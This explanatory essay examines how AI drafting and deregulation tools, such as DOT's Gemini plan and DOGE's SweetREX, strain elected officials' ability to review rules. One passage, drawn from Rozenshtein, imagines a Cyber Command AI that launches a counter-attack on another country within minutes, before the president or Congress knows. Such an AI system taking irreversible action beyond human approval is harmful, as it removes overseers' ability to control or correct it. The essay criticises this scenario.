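# Democratic accountability when government decisions are made faster than politicians can review them

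## How elected officials answer for rules they do not write

Democratic accountability means that people who hold public power have to explain their use of it to voters, or to representatives whom voters have chosen, and may lose that power if the explanation does not satisfy. In a modern state, it has to cover many decisions made by unelected people, such as the thousands of binding rules that civil servants and agency staff write each year. Politicians keep the legal right to stop or repeal those rules, and they take the praise and blame for them. Governments have begun to give parts of this work to AI systems, which can produce proposals faster than a minister or a committee can read them. Judging how this affects accountability requires knowing how it works when human officials draft the rules.

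### From voters to civil servants

In a parliamentary system such as the British or the Dutch, voters elect representatives, who delegate most of their authority to a cabinet of ministers. The ministers delegate much of theirs to civil servants or to more or less independent agencies. Political scientists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent, so representatives and ministers are both. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens describes how accountability runs the other way, with civil servants answering to their minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at elections.

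Parliamentary government delegates power along a single chain. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, credits this system with efficient decisions but counts weak accountability and a lack of transparency among its drawbacks. In the United States, the president and Congress both delegate to the agencies, so an agency has two principals, who may want different things. The European Commission answers to the European Parliament, which can, by a two-thirds vote, force the whole Commission to resign.

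### Why legislatures let others write rules

Legislatures debate, amend and pass primary legislation themselves. Delegated rules are binding rules that ministers, agencies or the European Commission make under powers a legislature has given them. In Britain, most of these rules are statutory instruments. In 2015, for example, British ministers used a power Parliament had delegated earlier to replace maintenance grants for poorer students with loans. They did this by regulations, without a new Act of Parliament. The House of Lords Constitution Committee recorded one MP's protest that this was a major change of policy rather than tinkering with thresholds (UK Parliament, *The Legislative Process*, 2018).

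The oldest argument for delegating rule-making is that it gives both Houses of Parliament more time for larger matters. Nobody proposes to pass every statutory instrument as an Act instead. According to a UK Parliament committee, Britain produced some 3,000 to 3,500 statutory instruments a year from the early 1990s to 2015, and only about 1,200 of them were subject to parliamentary scrutiny.

Legislatures also delegate to get expertise. People who know a field can work out how a law should apply to it, and can revise the rules when circumstances change without going back to the legislature. Asya Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), summarises a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which officials could earn more in the private sector. They master a subject only if they get discretion to use what they learn, and those who want discretion have strong views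 about policy. In this model neutral competence does not exist, so a legislature that wants experts has to accept some of their preferences.

Governments also seek delegated powers because they have not settled, even among themselves, what a policy should be. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, told the UK Parliament committee that this happens often, and a former chair of the Lords committee that vets such powers said much the same. The Constitution Committee called the practice constitutionally objectionable, and with reason, because leaving the policy out of the Act moves the real choice to a stage where Parliament looks less closely.

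Some critics object to delegation itself. The US Constitution vests all the legislative powers it grants in Congress, and the law professor David Schoenbrod argued in a 1993 book, reviewed by Ginsburg in *Delegation Running Riot*, that Congress therefore may not pass such power to anyone else. A separate, political objection is that delegation obscures who made a decision. Americans commonly credit President Obama's Affordable Care Act with free contraception, but the Act's more than 2,400 pages did not settle the matter. The Department of Health and Human Services did so by rule, as Magazinnik recounts from work by Rachel Potter. Politicians may benefit from this confusion. *Delegation and accountability*, by Fox and Jordan, uses a formal model to identify conditions under which handing a choice to an expert gives a politician plausible deniability with voters.

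### What accountability consists of

Bovens complains that "accountability" has become a dustbin for good intentions. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a term of praise for officials who behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, which is a relation that either exists or does not. The mechanism is more useful here because we can check whether each of its parts is present in a particular case.

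Accountability requires an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, the person or body to which the actor owes an account. In the case of the student loans, the actor is the minister and the forum is Parliament, though a court, an audit office or a journalist can also serve as a forum. The actor must be under some obligation to appear, because a minister who speaks about loans only when it suits them is engaged in publicity. The minister must explain why the government chose loans and why it did so now. The forum must be able to ask about the facts and about whether the minister was entitled to act, and then approve or condemn the policy. The actor may also face consequences.

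Bovens deliberately chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions". Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they often get results because parliament takes up their findings and presses the minister. Consequences can include a fine, a call to resign, damage to a reputation, or a veto, which is a legal power to stop or undo a measure. They only have to be possible, so a minister whom parliament questions and then applauds has still given an account.

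Several neighbouring ideas lack one or more of these parts:

- Transparency means that people can see what government does. Publishing the loan regulations makes questions possible, but it does not oblige anyone to ask them or to answer.
- Responsiveness means attending to what people want. A minister who consults students beforehand and gives way on some points has been responsive, and has so far faced no judgement.
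- Control is wider than accountability. A legislature can direct an agency through budgets, orders and statutes without hearing a word of explanation from it.
- Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that government has the right to rule. Bovens treats it as something that accountability may indirectly produce.

Accountability in this sense is retrospective, because actors explain their decisions after they have acted. Bovens adds that actors who expect a bad judgement often adjust their plans in advance, so retrospective accountability also shapes later policy. Timing still matters, because students cannot easily recover a lost year, even if a judgement that comes a year late can lead to a minister losing their job.

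Large organisations add a difficulty that Bovens, following Dennis Thompson, calls the problem of many hands. So many people work on a rule that no outsider can tell who contributed what, and some of them have left by the time it fails. One answer is to hold the organisation liable as a body, and another is to trace each person's share. Westminster systems mostly rely on hierarchy instead. The minister takes responsibility in Parliament for the entire department, then deals with subordinates in private. This gives Parliament one identifiable person to question, but that person may have had very little to do with the decision. Holding the minister responsible is fair only if the minister was in a position to find out about the decision and stop it.

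### Patrols and alarms

Legislatures have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise agencies. In police patrols, members and their staff routinely inspect agencies by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. With fire alarms, Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to watch agencies. It gives them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and it steps in when they complain.

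McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators who want re-election to prefer "fire alarms", where citizens and interest groups report problems with agencies, to "police patrols", where Congress looks for problems itself. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time on matters no voter cares about, while an alarm alerts them to a problem whose solution will earn them constituents' gratitude. Congress also has to do almost none of the watching itself. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that seldom patrols may still hold agencies firmly to account.

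That conclusion depends a good deal on who pulls the alarm. Cameron and Gordon (2021) warn in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that complainants are biased. For example, students protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low and keep quiet when the mark is too high. In the same way, people complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit, but not when it wrongly grants them one. Cameron and Gordon also note that some complainants object so often that those in charge stop listening. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that an individual legislator still has to decide to intervene after an alarm, and that scholars knew far less about those decisions than about the procedures that set off the alarm.

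Selin (2023) found in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein concludes that oversight has a significant effect on how agencies behave, but also judges Congress badly designed for the job.

Both methods exist to get information, and Lupia and McCubbins's *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994) shows why legislatures need it. In its model, policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, and an agency proposes a new policy to replace the existing one. The legislature accepts or rejects the proposal, and prefers whichever policy is closer to its ideal. Suppose the ideal is 0.5 and the existing policy is at 0.8, a distance of 0.3. A proposal at 0.6 would be an improvement because it is only 0.1 from the ideal, while one at 0.1 would be worse because it is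 0.4 away. A legislature that knows where each proposal lies will accept the first and reject the second, but one that does not know has the same vote and no way to tell how to cast it.

Lupia and McCubbins conclude that delegation becomes abdication when legislators cannot tell an agency's helpful actions from its harmful ones, even if they keep every power to reward and punish. Legislators can investigate for themselves, but this is slow and loses much of the benefit of delegating. They can also ask the agency, which may prefer not to tell them, or an informed outsider, who may have reasons to mislead them. To learn from either, legislators need to know something about the informant's motives. Lupia and McCubbins are fairly optimistic that Congress can arrange this. Their argument allows for a good deal of ignorance among legislators, but it assumes that someone well informed exists and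 has a motive to tell the truth.

### What an official needs in order to answer

Elected officials can answer for a decision that others made only if they know about it and have time to deal with it, an alternative to it, and the power to change it.

To know a measure, an official must have the text and also understand what it will do and why its drafters chose it, at least well enough to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

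Even under existing procedures, politicians have little time to review rules. Most British statutory instruments that go before Parliament become law without a vote unless one of the Houses annuls them, usually within 40 days, as the UK Parliament's *Negative procedure* explains. An instrument can take effect during that period, and members are not guaranteed a debate before it does. In 2016 the parliamentary committee that checks the legal drafting of instruments found an error in a set of housing regulations that had come into force two weeks earlier.

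With few exceptions, neither House can amend a statutory instrument, so members can reject a measure but cannot change it. A member who preferred smaller student grants to either full grants or none had no way to vote for them. "There is a veto or there is nothing at all," Baroness Smith of Basildon, then Labour's leader in the Lords, told the UK Parliament committee. Ministers can withdraw an instrument and bring back an improved one, but they still control the drafting.

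A body that can review rules but has no power to block them can only comment. The Lords committee that examines delegated powers in bills has expert advisers and a settled place in the timetable, and its chair estimated that the government accepted 66% of its recommendations. When ministers declined, she said, the committee was powerless unless the House took the matter up. Parliament as a whole can reject instruments made under such powers, but very rarely does. Constitutions tend to guarantee the power to refuse, but do much less to guarantee the staff, time and worked-out alternatives that would make a refusal sensible.

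AI systems affect each of these needs. A minister who doubts a rule can currently ask the civil servant who drafted it for the reasons. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a literature review, explains that governments keep a person in automated decisions because someone must take responsibility and give reasons the public can follow. It also warns that this person may make up the reasons afterwards, without having understood how the system reached its result. Complaints may work less well too. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) observes that the fault may lie in a system's aggregate effects rather than in any single decision that someone could appeal. People who see only their own case may never notice such a pattern, so they may never report it.

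A legislature with its own AI systems might read more and draft more alternatives than it could before. When such systems identify the problem, compare the options and write the rule, ministers and legislators keep their formal roles and their legal right to refuse, but they may lack the knowledge, time and alternatives to use that right. If so, they will still have to answer for decisions they can no longer examine.

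## Which parts of policy-making are being automated

Governments already use AI systems to sort consultation replies, search the law and write first drafts. They have announced much more, including an AI minister and a plan to delete half of all US federal regulations, though some of those announcements have had little substance so far. The effect on accountability depends on which part of the work the system does, because a minister gives up far more control when software picks the policy than when it corrects the cross-references in a rule.

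### The stages of making a rule

Suppose a transport department is considering longer rest breaks for lorry drivers. Its work begins when someone notices that tired drivers crash, and continues after the rule is in force.

| Stage | What an AI system can do | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Find that crashes cluster late in long shifts | Whether government should act |
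| Generating options | List longer breaks, shorter shifts and alertness monitors | Which options deserve serious work, and whether one is missing |
| Estimating effects | Predict deaths avoided and delivery costs for each option | How to weigh deaths against costs |
| Drafting | Write the legal text and the explanation | What the rule should achieve, and whether the text achieves it |
| Sorting consultation replies | Group thousands of replies by argument | Which arguments should change the rule |
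| Approval | Summarise the file | Whether to sign |
| Adjustment in operation | Recalculate the required break from new crash data | The target, the limits, and when to switch the system off |

The decisions in the right-hand column can pass to the system without a change in the law if officials get used to accepting its output.

AI has helped officials notice problems for about a decade. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration used it to process reports of drug side effects and found links it had previously missed, as Skerry (2026) recounts in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking. Outsiders can use it to find a government's mistakes too. In Estonia a member of the public built an AI error-finder that spotted a flaw in gambling legislation. The flaw was costing the state about €2 million a month in casino taxes, according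 to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

At the next stage, AI can supply alternatives to politicians who have nobody else to ask. Monique Priestley sits in the Vermont House of Representatives, whose members have no paid staff. She used language models (AI systems that generate text) to see how other states protect the personal data they hold. This led her to a Californian law, on which she based a bill of her own, McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

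So far, governments most often use AI to process consultation replies. Several US agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, use or are testing it on public comments, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, a news report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters. New Zealand's law-drafting office has been more cautious. It tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain each clause, and left the clauses to its lawyers.

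### Help, recommendations and rules that change themselves

If an official decides that drivers must take a 30-minute break after eight hours' driving and asks a language model to put the rule into legal language, the model is helping with drafting. If the model proposes the 30 minutes, it is making a recommendation. The official still decides whether to accept it, but starts from the model's answer.

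Rules that adjust themselves without a politician approving each change are older than AI. Since 1975, US Social Security benefits have risen automatically with consumer prices, by a formula that Congress chose and that anyone with the price index can check. With AI, a transport department might let a model reset the length of drivers' breaks every month to keep crashes below a target. The minister would approve the arrangement once, after which drivers could face a different rule each month.

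Drafting help can turn into a policy recommendation. If an official asks only for "a rule on driver rest", the system has to choose the length of the break, the exemptions and the starting date, and the official may not notice that it has made these policy choices. The wording of the request can also affect the draft, because language models tend to give users what they seem to want. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) therefore recommends that anyone reviewing a model's output should also see the prompts that produced it.

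### The Department of Transportation's plan

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation (DOT) attended a demonstration of how Gemini, Google's language model, could write regulations. ProPublica reported on it the following month, using department records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest.

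The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which a US agency sets out a planned rule and asks for comments. It had an explanatory preamble, but one employee noticed that it lacked the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into such preambles "word salad", although courts look there for an agency's reasons.

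One incomplete draft is weak evidence about what later models can do, and a second prompt might have produced the missing text. The demonstration is better evidence of how DOT expected its staff to work. The audience's keywords didn't specify a policy, so the policy would have had to come from Gemini.

At a meeting in January 2026, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important rules before agencies publish them. He said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to the meeting notes, he wanted rules that were "good enough" and said, "We're flooding the zone."

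Since President Trump returned to office, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, so it had fewer people to check Gemini's drafts. One employee at the demonstration concluded that staff would become proofreaders. Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

It is unclear how much of this happened. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published at the time. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration knew of no plan to do the same elsewhere. Two doubted Zerzan's claim, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

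DOT has since published an AI policy dated August 2026, although the effective date above the Secretary's signature still reads "JULY XX, 2026". The policy tells staff to "Use AI when appropriate" and requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate any AI results used for a final DOT action document. It does not mention Gemini or the 30-day target, has no special provisions for drafting rules, and does not explain what a proper review involves.

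Under the same policy, DOT automatically deletes prompts and outputs after seven days, so staff have to transfer anything that counts as an official record to another system before then. If a congressional committee asked a year later why a rule contained a particular exemption, it could see the exchange with the model only if someone had filed it.

The department also publishes a list of its AI uses, now titled *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory*. DOT updated the entry in October 2026, but the period it covers ended on 15 November 2025, a few weeks before the demonstration.

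### A tool for deleting regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, built a system that goes beyond drafting and recommends which existing rules to abolish. The system is called SweetREX, after the economics undergraduate who created it. DOGE pitched it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025 as a tool for "regulation extermination". HUD later released the guides and slides under freedom-of-information law as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, and they describe the procedure in detail.

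SweetREX takes one section of a regulation at a time, together with the statutes behind it, and assesses whether the law requires that section. It also applies nine criteria. Some are legal, such as whether the section exceeds the agency's powers, and others are political, such as whether the costs to private parties seem to outweigh the public benefits. The output is a spreadsheet with a row for each section and a recommendation to keep it, delete it or delete part of it.

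Staff agree or disagree with each recommendation, and the software drafts the repeal documents. After the public has commented, the software groups the comments by argument. Staff choose the arguments they want in the final rule, and a draft arrives by email within minutes.

DOGE assured staff that they would have full control over which regulations stayed, but its instructions describe elimination as "the default case". Employees should write three or four sentences to keep a section that SweetREX would delete, and about one sentence to delete a section that it would keep. They don't need to write anything to agree with a deletion. An employee still makes every decision, but agreeing with 200 deletions takes 200 clicks, while disagreeing with them takes 600 to 800 sentences. Goodwin and Salem's *FAR from the APA* describes the tool's recommendations as presumptively correct because staff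 had to justify any disagreement in writing.

PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory 'Delete' List* relays a *Washington Post* report of claims that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 HUD sections in under two weeks and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The tool's decisions are entries in a spreadsheet, and the agency still has to make a rule to remove each section.

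FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a person familiar with the documents who could not tell whether HUD had written or rescinded any rules based on SweetREX's recommendations. The Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, does not show this either. HUD's inventory of AI uses omits the tool, and its press office did not answer FedScoop's questions. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that officials also planned to have the software write new federal statutes, but does not report that it has done so.

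The approach has spread beyond DOGE. Ascher notes that the US Treasury has reported having its own tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the paperwork.

### Virginia, Britain, the Emirates and Albania

In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, with the aim of cutting regulation by a third. The software scans regulations and guidance for passages that agencies could streamline. Youngkin's office said agencies had already streamlined about a quarter of the state's regulatory requirements before the AI review began, so a reduction of a third would not show how much the software had contributed. McQue's article also listed the US Department of Education among Vulcan's clients, but the company's chief executive denied this in a comment under the article.

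The British government has published more about what its tools do. Its AI suite for civil servants, Humphrey, includes Consult, which sorts consultation replies into themes. During a 2025 review of the water sector, Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to government figures that Stokel-Walker reports. That is about a second and a half per reply, so the experts must have checked the themes or a sample. This may be enough for counting common arguments, but it could miss an unusual point that no theme captured.

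Humphrey also includes Lex, which helps officials research legislation, and Parlex, which searches past parliamentary debates and can help a minister's team anticipate how members will react to a policy. The government announced both in January 2025. Both tools supply information to officials, who still decide the policy. Neither has public results as specific as Consult's.

The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services and use AI to suggest amendments. At the time, the government forecast that this would speed up law-making by as much as 70%. Because the Emirates has no fully elected legislature, even complete success there would be little evidence of how voters' representatives could keep up.

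In the most radical-sounding case, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella in September 2025 as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant that helped people obtain official documents on a government website. Rama planned for it to take over awarding public contracts step by step. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so parliament could still question a person about it.

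### Designing policy by optimisation

None of these governments has given an AI system a goal and let it work out the policy, but researchers have done so in simulation. Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a small artificial economy in which workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. The workers differ in skill and learn by trial and error how to do well for themselves. A second learning system, the planner, sets income tax rates, observes how the workers respond, and revises the rates over many simulated lifetimes.

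The planner needs a number to maximise. In one version, Zheng and colleagues used

social welfare = equality × productivity,

where productivity is total income and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An economy with an income of 1,000 and an equality score of 0.5 rates 500. A tax that lowered income to 800 but raised equality to 0.7 would rate 560, so the planner would prefer it. By this measure its taxes did 16% better than those from a standard formula in economics, the Saez framework. The workers learned to game the system by alternating between high and low incomes, and the planner learned to allow for it.

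The result depends on the choice of goal. A planner that maximised income alone would reject the tax in the example. People elect politicians to make this kind of choice, and a legislature that voted on the formula would arguably make a clearer decision than one that voted on a long list of tax bands. But its members would have to foresee the formula's effects, and even the researchers had to run the simulation to find them.

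Karten and colleagues (2025) replaced the simple simulated workers with language models in *LLM Economist*. Each model plays a person with an occupation, an income and preferences that match US census data, and another language model proposes the tax schedule. In some runs the simulated people also vote periodically on who should be the planner, which improved results further. This population is more realistic, but the voters are still language models, and no finance ministry sets taxes this way. Officials could still use such a system for recommendations. If a government let the planner change the rates each year without a new vote, its tax law would update automatically.

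### Was drafting ever the slow part?

Many sceptics think that faster drafting will change little. Skerry argues that agencies seldom lack ideas for rules and that their largest obstacle is corporate and political opposition to finishing them. Southern California's air pollution authority, for example, had a proposal ready to phase out gas-powered appliances, but rejected it after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing it. Drafting the proposal faster would have made no difference, and AI had made it easier for opponents to object.

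DOT's experience supports Skerry. On 16 May 2025 the department proposed a rule about its own rulemaking procedures. The comment period closed a month later, with 18 comments received, most of them favourable. DOT published the final version, with a few changes, on 27 April 2026, more than ten months after comments closed. It is unclear from these dates what staff did in that time, but replying to 18 comments can hardly have taken most of it.

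That rule, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), requires an additional round of public comment, either before or after the formal proposal, for any DOT rule that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year. DOT added this step for its most expensive rules about three months after its general counsel had called for drafts in 20 minutes. Zerzan's target also covers only the work until a draft reaches OIRA, before White House review and public comment.

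All of this would be true even if the models made no mistakes. The public would need just as long to read a perfect draft from Gemini, and officials would still have to agree on what they wanted, which they often work out by writing. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," says Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law quoted by Ascher.

Skerry also expects human checking to take longer than having experts do the work themselves, which is less convincing as a general rule. Checking Consult's themes took 22 hours, surely less time than civil servants would have needed to read 50,000 replies, although checking that a legal argument has overlooked nothing may be much harder.

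The case against fast drafting is also weaker when the software handles other stages. DOGE estimated in its slides that analysing 100,000 comments took about 36 hours of human work. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that this was wildly incorrect because the job often took weeks. If the official is right, sorting comments was one of the slow stages, and a tool that did it well would save more time than DOGE promised. SweetREX can also draft direct final rules, which skip the usual proposal stage for uncontroversial changes unless someone raises a serious objection.

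Delays in the later stages also slow each rule down more than they limit the number of rules. Fifty proposals can go through a one-month comment period at the same time, as long as somebody has written them all. Until recently a department needed lawyers to do that, and DOT has lost more than 100 of them. Gemini may do little to speed up any single rule there, but it could let the remaining staff start many more at once, which is presumably what Zerzan meant by flooding the zone.

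## How decisions come to outrun political review

Speed can mean how quickly officials make one decision, how many decisions they make each week, or how soon a decision becomes hard to reverse. A government can be fast in one of these ways and slow in the others. For example, a department that uses Gemini can draft a rule in minutes and can also start fifty rules at once, and these two kinds of speed cause politicians different problems.

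### Three meanings of speed

Suppose a model generates a proposal for longer breaks for lorry drivers, a minister approves it an hour later, and the rule takes effect a year after that. Nobody outside the department could question the decision before the minister made it, but parliament has a year to examine and reject it.

Suppose that 80 rules arrive every week, each after two years of careful work. A member of parliament could study any one of them thoroughly, but the members could not study them all.

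Slow, rare decisions can also escape review. A ministry might spend three years deciding to demolish a railway station, which contractors then demolish in a weekend. The review window is the time in which elected officials can still stop a measure or undo it at acceptable cost. The window for the station closes when demolition starts, while the one for the drivers' breaks stays open for years, although repeal gets more expensive as haulage firms hire staff and rewrite timetables to suit the rule.

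Some decisions are so easy to reverse that their speed and number hardly matter. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) mentions US government systems that block more than a billion suspicious network connections a year, or about 30 a second. No politician reviews them. If the software blocks a harmless connection, staff can unblock it, and Congress can ask how often this happens without looking at individual cases.

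### Measures that become law unread

Review capacity is the number of measures that elected officials and their staff can examine properly in a given time. A hypothetical committee can read 20 measures a week. Under its disapproval procedure, a measure becomes law at the end of the week unless the committee objects. Most British statutory instruments work in a similar way, but with a longer wait. One measure in 20 has a serious fault. The committee always finds the fault if it reads the measure, but it cannot tell beforehand which measures are faulty.

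| Measures arriving per week | Read | Become law unread | Share read | Faults found per week, on average | Faults missed per week, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 100% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 1 | 3 |

The 60 measures the committee did not reach are already law by Monday and have left its agenda, so no backlog builds up to show that it is overloaded. Its records may even look better than before. Over 50 weeks, a committee that receives 16 measures a week reads all 800 and finds about 40 faults, while one that receives 80 a week reads 1,000 of 4,000 and finds about 50. The second committee's annual report would show more work and more mistakes caught, even though about 150 faulty measures became law that year.

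Under prior approval, the unread measures would have to wait. After ten weeks there would be 600 of them, enough to occupy the committee for another 30 weeks. Ministers would be complaining and might well demand a weaker procedure, but at least everyone would know about the problem.

The committee could improve on these figures by choosing well what to read. It would have time to spare if it could identify the four faulty measures among the 80. It can't rely on the explanatory notes for this, because the department writes them and a drafter who has overlooked a fault will not mention it. If the committee instead spent a quarter of the usual time on each measure, it could report that it had read all 80 without having examined any of them properly.

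### Eisenhower's instructions

A decision that takes minutes and cannot be undone seems to leave no room for review. President Eisenhower faced this problem in the 1950s, when a Soviet attack might have destroyed American forces before anyone could reach him. He authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. The instructions stayed secret for four decades, until *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published most of the text.

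The commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe. They could act only in response to certain kinds of attack, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or whoever was acting in the president's place.

Eisenhower approved the guidelines in May 1957, and work on the detailed instructions continued until May 1960. When he reviewed a draft in June 1958, he objected that giving this authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he wanted the deputy defence secretary to meet them to make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

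Eisenhower therefore kept a good deal of control over the decision, even though he might never have had the chance to make it himself. He had three years to review the rule, while a commander might have had only minutes to apply it. But he could not review the commander's judgement of the facts, such as whether an assault was "major". The instructions also did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad. As Burr points out, if Soviet-led troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

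The public had no such control, because it did not learn that the instructions existed until the early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* describes documents suggesting that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force. Americans therefore voted in 1960 and 1964 without knowing who besides the president could start a nuclear war. Congress could have debated the conditions in any of those years, so the need for speed does not explain the secrecy. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak to allied governments and worried that those governments might then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or expel American forces.

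### A counter-attack before the president wakes

Rozenshtein imagines a similar arrangement with software in the commander's place. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military AI probes the systems that control the power grid on the American east coast. Within 30 milliseconds, an AI system at US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, detects the probe. It estimates a 99.7% probability that the probe is reconnaissance for a future attack. Less than a second later, it has rejected the options of monitoring, probing back and blocking, and chosen a counter-attack, which existing protocols authorize it to launch.

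Within three minutes of the probe, the software has taken the other country's air defences offline, disrupted its military communications and destabilised its power grids. An officer learns of this at 3:51. The president hears about it at breakfast. Congressional leaders find out later that day, when CNN breaks the story.

Rozenshtein says that this president had no role in the operation, but somebody must have approved its protocols. They are much looser than Eisenhower's, which let commanders act alone only in response to a major attack, and only if they could not reach the president in time. Here the software strikes back at a probe that has damaged nothing, while the president is asleep but could presumably be reached by telephone. If the probe was preparation for a later attack, even a temporary block might have left time to wake her. The protocols could have let the software block intruders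 at once but required a person's approval before it attacked another country.

Rozenshtein is more persuasive about what happens after an attack. Secrecy keeps the details from Congress and the courts, and even the officials in charge may be unable to explain why the software attacked. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination the "double black box". Eisenhower could tell his deputy defence secretary to ask the commanders how they understood their orders. A president could tell Cyber Command to test its software on thousands of simulated attacks, but the tests would give less assurance about an attack unlike any of the simulations.

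### Calderoli's 82 million amendments

Politicians can also overwhelm each other with volume. In September 2015 Roberto Calderoli, a Northern League politician and a vice-president of the Italian Senate, submitted 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform that would have replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber. A computer program had generated them by changing one letter or full stop at a time, according to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015).

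An unread amendment does not become law, but the Senate has to dispose of it before the bill can go forward, so Calderoli's flood of amendments threatened to stop the reform. Under a disapproval procedure, by contrast, unread rules take effect. The overload in the Senate was also obvious. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, told members that assessing all the amendments would take about 17 years, according to the official record, Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015). That is about six seconds for each amendment, working day and night.

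By then Calderoli had withdrawn some ten million amendments, and Grasso refused to receive the remaining 72 million. He said he could not examine so many within the timetable the Senate had voted for, and that accepting them would let anyone block parliament indefinitely. He did not rule on their content. About 385,000 other amendments remained to be examined, according to Adnkronos' *Italy's Senate speaker says over 70 million amendments to key reform bill* (2015).

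Senators from several parties objected to the precedent. Senator Crimi of the Five Star Movement asked who would set the limit in future. He said a president of the chamber might decide that 1,000 amendments were too many if only a day was available, or 100 if only a few hours were left. Grasso replied that Crimi's own party had submitted a reasonable 117, and that the difference between this and Calderoli's 85 million showed what was abnormal. This was a good answer about Calderoli's amendments, but it left later presidents to choose the limit.

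The next day, the government still faced 19 secret votes that it might lose on the first article of the reform. A senator from the governing party proposed an amendment that would rewrite the article, making the other amendments to it and the secret votes lapse. Italians call this device a kangaroo because it jumps over the other amendments. Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato scontro sul canguro che cancella 19 voti segreti* reports that Calderoli, who had tried to block the bill, called it an attack on democracy. He had a point, since a kangaroo removes serious amendments as well as frivolous ones.

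Grasso could safely reject Calderoli's amendments unread because moving a full stop is not a serious proposal. A language model could write thousands of amendments that differ in substance. The Senate's current software for grouping similar amendments would help less with these, and a presiding officer would find it much harder to justify ignoring them.

### Does a faster society favour executives?

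Some theorists argue that speed moves power from legislatures to presidents and ministers even if nobody sets out to overwhelm anyone. The political scientist William Scheuerman, in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, made this case in 2002, drawing on the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa. Scheuerman was writing about how constitutions change, but the argument also applies to ordinary rules:

1. Society is speeding up. Technology advances faster, occupations change within a generation, and people fit more into a day.
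2. Laws therefore go out of date sooner, and governments need to respond to events more quickly.
3. Legislatures need time, because many people with different views have to hear each other out. A legislature that hurries gives up the deliberation that justifies its authority.
4. Executives can act quickly, because one person is in charge.
5. The more speed matters, therefore, the more power executives gain.

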